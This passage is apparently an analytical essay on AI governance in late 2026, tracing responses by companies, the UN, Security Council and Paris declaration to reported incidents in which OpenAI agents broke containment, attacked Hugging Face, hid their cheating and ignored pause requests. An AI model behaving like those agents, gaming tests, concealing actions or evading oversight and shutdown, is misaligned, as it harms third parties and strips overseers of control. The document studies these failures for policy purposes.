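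That forecast depends on abilities growing quickly while alignment and containment stay about as bad as they were in July. Neither is certain, and OpenAI had already begun to tighten its precautions. Amodei also described the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", which leaves out the ones that refused to join in. In OpenAI's account, agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

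His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
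- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he still thought a pause then would have made little sense, because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have learned little from them about deception or cheating. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, the models had become good subjects for research, and an extra year or two would be worth a lot. His argument is reasonable for alignment research, but a slower pace could also have given governments time to build testing bodies and write laws, which they already needed in 2023.

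Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported Amodei the same day (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). Altman agreed on the "need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, 2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for a slowdown. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had signed a warning that placed no demands on their companies. This time they accepted in principle that their companies should make sacrifices, though only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic.

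In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. Outside evaluators would help address this objection, provided the company they evaluate can't choose or dismiss them. Otherwise a government would have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how slowly it was developing AI.

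### "Hoax" and hegemony

Donald Trump replied on 14 September with a post calling the idea of AI taking over and destroying humanity "a HOAX", quoted in Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026). He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said any slowdown would only benefit China. He also considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

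The posts combined several different worries. Someone can object to a data centre because of its electricity use without expecting AI to take over the world. Trump could fairly doubt the prediction of a future takeover, but the break-ins had already happened, and the companies responsible had admitted to them. Three months earlier, his own Commerce Department had considered Anthropic's models sensitive enough to force their withdrawal. The administration was evidently willing to restrict AI when it worried about who might use it, but much less willing to accept that a model might be dangerous whoever was using it.

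Chinese state media made nearly the opposite accusation to Trump's, saying that Amodei was using Cold War tactics to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The accusation had some basis, because Amodei argued in his essay that pacing could give developers more time without sacrificing the United States' lead, and his second step was for democratic countries to organise themselves before turning to the others. A Chinese official could easily read that as a proposal for China to stay behind. But Amodei also called for a global agreement, and Chinese leaders had been asking for human control of AI since 2023. State media questioned his motives but did not answer his point about what the agents had done.

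The two responses show why his third step would be the hardest. Trump thought slowing down would help China, while Chinese state media thought Amodei's version of a slowdown would help America. An agreement would have to convince both sides that it gave neither country an advantage.

### Why the incidents persuaded people

Some politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders cited admissions by AI developers and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late". France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on the risks of increasingly capable AI.

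Part of the explanation is that the victim of the break-in, Hugging Face, had its own records. Politicians had long suspected executives of exaggerating AI's dangers to advertise its power, and some people suspected OpenAI's disclosure of doing the same. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but Hugging Face had reported the attack before it knew whose model was responsible, which suggests the incident was not staged for publicity. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then investigated the models' behaviour independently.

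The incidents also took away an easy reason to dismiss the risks. British officials had called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical" in 2023, and the White House had associated the fear with science fiction in 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls sceptics who said the frightening scenarios required someone to "magically" obtain billions of dollars of computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. After July 2026 a catastrophe was still hypothetical, but an AI system had ignored its limits and attacked strangers. Ten years earlier Amodei had needed an imaginary cleaning robot to explain reward hacking, and now he could point to something that had happened to a real company.

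It probably helped even more that this was a cyberattack. In 2016, it was nobody's job to work out what to do about advanced AI, but every large government has people who deal with hackers, and Mythos Preview had already got them thinking about AI in the spring. But a minister who treats the break-in as an ordinary security failure will ask for better firewalls, which would help, and may never ask why the agents tried to break in.

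Yet the incidents did not have this effect immediately. In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its writer disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, but the slow response supports his complaint. Brockman's "AGI era", Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came six to eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, and Reuters credits Coxon's posts in particular with upending the industry. Most people see little meaning in a log of 17,600 actions until someone who understands it resigns over it. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had a similar effect in 2023.

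The earlier decade of argument also helped. It had produced the term "reward hacking", which OpenAI used in its explanation, and the outside group that both companies asked for an independent investigation. Without it, officials might have mistaken the incidents for an unusually persistent computer virus. But argument alone had never given officials a reason to act by a particular date, and the incidents came closer to doing so.

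Even then, the effect was uneven. The US Congress had made little progress on AI bills by mid-September, and Trump did not take back the word "hoax". But less than two weeks after using it, he agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

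## The United Nations and Paris statements, September to December 2026

World leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That week and again in November, governments endorsed stronger language about losing control of AI than they had at Bletchley, but fewer governments endorsed it, and none of the texts created a legal duty.

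### Monday: the UN's scientists

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping the agents that had broken into Hugging Face did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents.

The panel was just over a year old. Sunak and von der Leyen had both wanted something like it in 2023, modelled on the panel on climate change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, traces its origins to an advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023 and a Global Digital Compact that all 193 member states adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members, who come from every region and don't represent their governments. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.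 The panel writes yearly reports and shorter briefs, which can inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The UN has no power to review or approve its findings.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so when the two assessments agree, a minister is not really getting two independent opinions.

In July the panel had published a preliminary report on AI's benefits and harms. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, the scientists wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In the United Nations announcement, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, talked instead about displaced workers and communities left dependent on systems not designed for them.

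The September brief dealt only with the break-in. According to the panel, the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious worry is that agents trained with current methods can develop "goals of their own", knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards designed today may then fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

The agents had broken rules to pass a test OpenAI had set them, but someone who read only the panel's summary might easily take that phrase to mean something much stranger.

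Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are roughly the three conditions in his February report, but the panel defined loss of control more loosely, as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The break-in fits the panel's definition fairly well but doesn't meet the February one. An official who read both documents could reasonably ask Bengio whether people had lost control of AI that summer.

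The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable either. It said that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News article carried by Global Issues, said instead that "firewalls" were unravelling. A firewall is a network security tool, so this wording pointed readers towards the cybersecurity lesson and away from the one that worried the panel more.

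On Friday Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. One might expect such donors to want OpenAI's failures played down, but the brief emphasised them. However, some philanthropists who put money into AI companies also fund work on extreme risks, so the ties could bias the panel in either direction. The possible bias matters more for the panel's judgement of what might come next than for the facts of the break-in, which readers can check against the records of Hugging Face and OpenAI.

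### The Call for Control

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched their own text the same day. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) begins by stating that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and got into real-world systems without authorisation. At Bletchley, governments could say only that substantial risks "may arise". The leaders insisted that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they did not mention misalignment or explain why an AI system might escape control.

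They made three requests. They wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Only a government can make testing mandatory, so the word is odd in a request to companies. Tying the testing to deployment is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was never meant for release, so a rule about testing before deployment might not have covered it. More testing without better containment also gives agents more chances to escape.

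They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This would help fill a gap in Africa, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa both signed.

The most ambitious request, that UN member states "explore creating an international institution", is also the most tentatively worded. The institution would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Bringing states together at those points would fill a gap left in 2016, when the White House asked officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI but didn't decide what should happen when one was reached. Somebody would still have to choose the thresholds and persuade the countries with the most advanced models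 to report crossing them.

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Among the others were Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Lawrence Wong of Singapore and von der Leyen. Published counts of the countries differ. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) gives 20, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 on 22 September. The Call was open to further signatures, so one country may have joined overnight. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 22 countries probably comes from counting leaders rather than countries.

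Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the missing AI powers. None of the 20 countries has a developer of the very best models, so most signatories were asking for rules on other countries' companies. Von der Leyen was in a stronger position, because the Commission enforces the EU's AI Act and can restrict access to a very large market. Britain's absence is the most surprising. Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain led the G20 in 2027, and he may have preferred not to commit himself yet.

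### Tuesday: the General Assembly

In his farewell address, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, a phrase close to Amodei's language. Days earlier he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". Kamala Harris had also used "existential" in a broader sense in 2023.

He also warned of "killer robots", which are largely a separate problem. Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes an American professor who said that a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, had chosen a target by itself in August and killed three Ukrainians. Such a drone may be doing what the army that launched it wants, in which case better alignment would not have prevented the deaths. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist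 quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), complained that the phrase "evokes a science-fiction villain". She wanted the public to ask who had authorised a machine to attack and who would answer for the result. The UN's scientific panel could be of little help here because it is not allowed to address military AI.

Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who had launched the Call the day before, pressed for stronger controls. This was a bigger change for Macron, because the statement from his February 2025 summit had not mentioned alignment or repeated Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

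Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position, and says the White House and its allies are isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. That seems right about ground rules in general, but it is less true of global rules, which Russia also resisted. By the end of that week, Trump had also agreed with Xi to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so he was willing to accept at least a small arrangement with one rival.

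### Wednesday: four witnesses at the Security Council

The Security Council had discussed AI before, but its meeting on 23 September was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in fields such as biology, chemistry and computer security. This argument about misuse was probably the easiest way to bring the subject within the Council's remit, though most of the summer's alarm came from agents that nobody had told to attack anyone.

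Bengio spoke first. In 2025 he had illustrated misalignment for the Council with deepfakes and invented facts, which were poor examples of it. His new speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, gave a much better one. He told ambassadors that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He said they had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

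Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power.

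Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but he said the agents' behaviour was well documented and independent experts had validated it. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said. His reply holds for the break-in at Hugging Face, which had its own records of the attack, but it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Two days earlier, Bengio's own panel had declined to predict a severe loss of control.

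He was just as blunt about the companies' claim that competition traps them. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, in a passage that Stanciuc quotes at more length. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Each company can stop training its next model whenever it likes, but it can't stop its competitors on its own, and the executives' argument had always been about those competitors.

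Sam Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. It's not obvious that OpenAI meets this demanding standard. Twenty days earlier it had released Astra while its chief scientist was saying that more capable models are harder to understand. In 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. This time, in Xinhua's account, he asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and the operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. He did say that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

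Amodei began with good news, a molecular machine that Anthropic had just announced and that might one day be useful in gene therapy. Then he told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". When his co-founder Jack Clark had addressed the same body in 2023, he had not gone nearly so far. Amodei distinguished misuse, such as a biological weapon designed with AI, from a loss of control if AI's abilities grow faster than developers can manage. He proposed:

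- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security

The list does not include slowing down, the subject of his essay eleven days earlier. He may have expected such a request to fail, since the United States and China both have a veto. His first proposal is the most likely to succeed because hardly any government would defend using AI to make biological weapons, but it does not address misalignment.

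Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, spoke as the victim. He wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the logs of everything an agent wrote and did, so that outsiders could work out what had happened without waiting weeks for the company's version. This would require companies to keep the logs, and OpenAI had accidentally deleted some of its agents' messages while repairing a service.

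Delangue, unlike the others, thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", which could let attackers outmatch defenders and leave a few companies or countries far ahead of the rest. He therefore wanted more open-source AI. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so he stood to gain from this, though defenders do need good tools. Open models are harder to reconcile with Bengio's worries, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Delangue also warned that describing AI in human terms or with images from science fiction could increase public fear.

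### How the governments answered

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister chairing the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Delangue objected to this kind of image, but HAL is a better choice than most. It turns on the astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it, partly to complete its mission, which is roughly the argument about instrumental convergence. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barrot also said that AI's abilities should develop no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. This amounts to an endorsement of pacing. He wanted countries to write the rules together within the UN.

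Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, received the executives most warmly. He told the Council that the executives were saying preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards. Britain had convened the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, but its own statement did not mention existential risk. Miliband's government was much less eager to act at home and rejected a ban on superintelligence.

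Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. The executives had mostly asked for common tests and incident reports, which don't require anyone to pause. But Kratsios could fairly object that common standards need someone to write and enforce them, and the US government did not want the UN in that role. Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology.

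China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also called for cooperation and wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him describing AI as "a shared asset for all humanity" and warning against "digital hegemony". He told countries not to form cliques in technology and force others to take sides, and recommended open-source models, a Chinese strength. These views are compatible with worrying about losing control of AI, as Xi has said he does, but most of the complaints in press accounts of Fu's speech were about American power. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI, but thought each state should decide how, in talks between governments that proceed by consensus.

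Nearly all the Council's members could support human control in principle and still disagree about who should exercise it. The United States and Russia, for different reasons, wanted each country to make its own decisions, while France and the United Kingdom wanted common rules.

Incident reporting was the most widely supported request. All four witnesses and the leaders who signed the Call had asked for some version of it. That same day, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and one of the signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to The News International, Australia had learned of this only months after it happened.

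Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI, "but it hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) and listed what he thought every country should do at once: license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. Unlike most of what leaders had asked for, these measures would not need the UN. A single country could adopt them, but it could make much difference only if it had a large market or had the companies on its territory.

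Aguirre also said the companies "have already lost control of their products". By the panel's definition, this is arguable for the agents in the summer's incidents. It is misleading as a description of the companies' products in general, which hundreds of millions of people were using without such incidents.

### The Paris declaration

France followed up on 9 November with a declaration that companies and campaigners could sign as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories:

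| Group | Signatories on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Bengio signed for LawZero. Five of the six governments had already signed the Call in September, so France was the only new one. The United States, China and Britain again did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. But the two companies whose agents had caused the summer's incidents did sign, as did the company that one of them had attacked.

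The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They said it should focus on dangerous misuse and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". No earlier declaration by heads of government in the Bletchley series had described these risks so plainly. At Bletchley, diplomats had settled for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The new phrase uses the usual terms for the cause and the possible result, so an official can look both up. But far fewer countries signed up to the clearer wording than the 28 that had endorsed Bletchley's.

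It probably helped that Bengio, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, since all three had used these terms for years. Events that summer had also made the terms harder to dismiss as theory.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which might contain testing tools and the results of stress tests. If they do this, outsiders could compare models from different companies much more easily. How much they can compare will depend on who decides which findings are sensitive, because a company could withhold an embarrassing result by claiming, sometimes correctly, that publishing it would help attackers.

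The signatories' strongest promise is to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The promise applies across a model's whole life cycle, so unlike a rule about testing before deployment, it would cover a model that a company uses only internally. Its weakness is that where a government has set no standards, a company has nothing to comply with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States had neither signed the declaration nor passed a law setting such standards.

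### Bills, investigations and a delay

A declaration can help bring about binding rules, but someone still has to write and enforce them. By early December there was progress in Washington and Brussels, and at Anthropic.

In the US Congress, members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they would reach:

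- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

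The SAFE AI Act fits the events of the summer best. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed in May that its agents were leaving messages for one another, and Hugging Face was exactly the kind of third party the draft is meant to cover. An approval rule that applies only at release could miss an internal model. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, a long time by the standards of 2026. None of the three proposals was law, and any bill Congress had not passed by early January would lapse with the old Congress. Trump, who had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, could also veto a new bill.

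Since August the AI Act had allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

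Unlike a declaration, an investigation would be a legal act and could lead to penalties. It might still fail, since some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach, as The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the most capable general-purpose models could be least regulated when their developers know least about them. If the Commission wins, companies would have a strong legal reason to contain their tests properly, regardless of what they have signed.

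On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable, which would slightly slow recursive self-improvement.

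Bengio had told the Security Council that the companies could slow down if they chose, and Anthropic was now doing so, shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public. No law required it to wait, and none would stop it from changing its mind. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", modelled the effect of the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay may be more useful than this suggests if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next system safer. But the estimate supports what the executives had been saying about competition, that a company slowing down alone gives the world very little extra time.

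## What changed between the research and the official texts

Researchers described the dangers of advanced AI in far more detail than a declaration can hold, so officials had to choose what to keep. Six problems recur in the research:

- Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when o3 earned a good score by copying the answer.
- A model may learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward, like the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot.
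- A model may deceive the people who supervise it.
- People may have to oversee systems more capable than they are.
- Nobody fully understands what happens inside the models.
- AI may speed up the development of its own successors.

The table shows whether these problems appear in four texts: the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government; the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024); the Call for Control, from the website of the President of the Republic of Finland; and the Dutch government's copy of the November 2026 Paris declaration, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). "Stated" means that the signatories named the problem. "Implied" means that their wording was broad enough to cover the problem, but only someone who already knew about it would find it there.

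| Research problem | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified goals | Implied: "alignment with human intent" | Implied: "misuse or misalignment" | Absent | Implied: "model misalignment" |
| Unintended generalisation from training | Implied by the same words | Implied by the same words | Absent | Implied by the same words |
| Deceptive behaviour | Absent ("deceptive content" means fakes) | Stated: "manipulation and deception" | Implied: "circumventing testing safeguards" | Absent ("circumvention of safeguards" means by people) |
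| Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers | Implied: "appropriate human oversight" | Implied: "evade human oversight" | Implied: "human direction, oversight and control" | Implied: "growing autonomy" |
| Understanding models' internals | Implied: "not fully understood" | Stated: "interpretability" | Absent | Absent |
| Recursive self-improvement | Absent | Absent | Absent (only "the pace of development") | Absent |

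The table leaves out the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which does not discuss loss of control.

The Dutch copy of the Paris declaration also names three signatories missing from the Canadian one, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. That brings the total to nine governments, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six. The other three may have joined late. If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed the declaration in Paris even though it had stayed out of the Call.

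### A name without a cause

Ministers in Seoul used the word "misalignment" two and a half years before the Paris declaration, but the signatories did not explain in any of the four texts how a system comes to have the wrong aims. The omission matters because the two causes in the table need different work. A developer who rewarded the wrong thing can improve the scoring, but one whose reward was fine has to find out what the model learned from it instead, which is much harder.

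Arms control treaties don't need to explain nuclear fission, because the people who carry them out already agree on how it works. Officials who carry out the Paris declaration, by contrast, will have to decide which tests count, with little help from the text. A separate technical document can fill this gap, as the EU's code of practice partly does.

Of all the summit texts, the Seoul ministers' statement came closest to describing a mechanism. The ministers wrote about a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and the word "propensity" implies that a dangerous system needs a disposition as well as an ability. Their examples included deception and a system copying itself without permission. Heads of government did not sign this statement themselves. They had met the day before and endorsed a more general text about safety, innovation and inclusivity, reproduced in the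 Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

By 2026 some of that detail had gone. The Seoul statement and the Call for Control describe AI systems getting round safeguards, whereas the Paris declaration describes people doing so, who may use "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. That is a real problem with models anyone can download, but it is misuse rather than misalignment. The Paris signatories clearly named misalignment and loss of control, but wrote less than the Seoul ministers had about what a misaligned system might do.

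### No number, and no reasoning either

None of the official texts gives a probability. The omission is less serious because researchers had no agreed figure to pass on. Governments could still have asked companies for the reasoning behind claims that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good example of such reasoning.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic's argument works. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as holding back effort on safety research, hiding code that would help a later misaligned model, or copying itself to outside computers. It then separates misalignment that staff have observed from misalignment that nobody has noticed, and divides the unnoticed kind by whether it would affect almost everything the model does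 or appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, Anthropic roughly multiplies how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely it is that nobody would stop it in time.

Anthropic is certain that some misalignment exists, since staff have seen examples, but expects little harm from the kind they have seen. It thinks misalignment that affects everything and goes unnoticed is very unlikely, but is only somewhat confident that staff would stop the harm from it. The guide calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", which seems fair. Setting them out still lets a minister's adviser see which step is weakest and ask about it.

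The adviser would get less from the Paris declaration. In it, developers committed to disclose a model's "known risks", but the most worrying part of Anthropic's analysis concerns risks nobody knows about.

### "Alignment is not solved"

Taylor and colleagues wrote those four words for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the same day, explains that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. British officials had called the problem unsolved in their discussion paper before Bletchley, so governments have had this information since the first summit, but it is missing from all four texts.

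The leaders who launched the Call wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They were demanding a result, and a reader could easily assume that companies know how to achieve it and only need to try harder. The Paris signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards. That approach works well for food hygiene because people know how to keep a kitchen clean. A standard for AI can require secure test systems, monitoring and records, but it can't yet require a developer to prove that a model's aims are right, because nobody has a reliable way to check.

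If alignment is unsolved, governments need to fund research and possibly allow time for it, as well as enforce rules. The Paris signatories agreed to develop evaluation tools together but did not commit to funding alignment research. I suspect few leaders would have objected to a sentence admitting that the problem is unsolved, since it would not have obliged anyone to do anything. Their finance ministries could also have learned from it why alignment research needed money.

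### A switch that nobody presses

In Paris, developers made a new commitment to have a reliable way of switching off any model whose operation is "within their control", even if it is still in training or only the company uses it. This improves on the Call, whose request for testing before deployment might not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The words "within their control" make the promise realistic, because a company can't switch off a copy somebody has downloaded. They also exclude the case that worries researchers most, in which a system has copied itself to computers the company doesn't own.

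A shutdown mechanism also does nothing if nobody tries to use it. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July, but for about a week it didn't know there was anything to stop. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes the steps that have to come first: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

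People may also leave a system running because switching it off would be too disruptive. A hospital might have used AI to schedule its operations for five years and no longer employ anyone who could do the job by hand. Its manager would be able to switch the system off, but wouldn't do so just because they suspected a problem. This is the passive loss of control that British officials described in 2023, and none of the four texts covers it. The Paris signatories wrote that they aimed to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", but wide adoption produces this kind of dependence. A shutdown rule would do more good if essential services also had to practise working without their AI systems.

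### Killer robots and film plots

Diplomats used the term "human control" before they discussed alignment. In their talks on autonomous weapons, it mainly concerns who decides to fire. Alignment concerns whether a system does what the people in charge of it intended. Either problem can occur without the other. A missile defence system that fires automatically and hits exactly what its designers wanted isn't misaligned, even though no person decides to fire. The agents at OpenAI were misaligned even though they had no weapons.

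Speakers and reporters often moved from one meaning to the other without saying so. António Guterres's farewell speech covered both the pacing of AI and "killer robots", and Borenstein and Peltz's news report on the Security Council meeting put the executives' warnings next to the story of the Russian drone. A reader who takes these for one subject may conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons would address both, but such a ban would not have affected anything that happened at Hugging Face.

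Language borrowed from films causes a different confusion. On 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, METR's president, testified at a US Senate hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title suggests an enemy intent on harming the United States, but the agents at Hugging Face had been looking for the answers to a test. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable, factual information about what people had observed. The subcommittee holding the hearing was also responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so Congress still seemed to have no obvious place for the subject.

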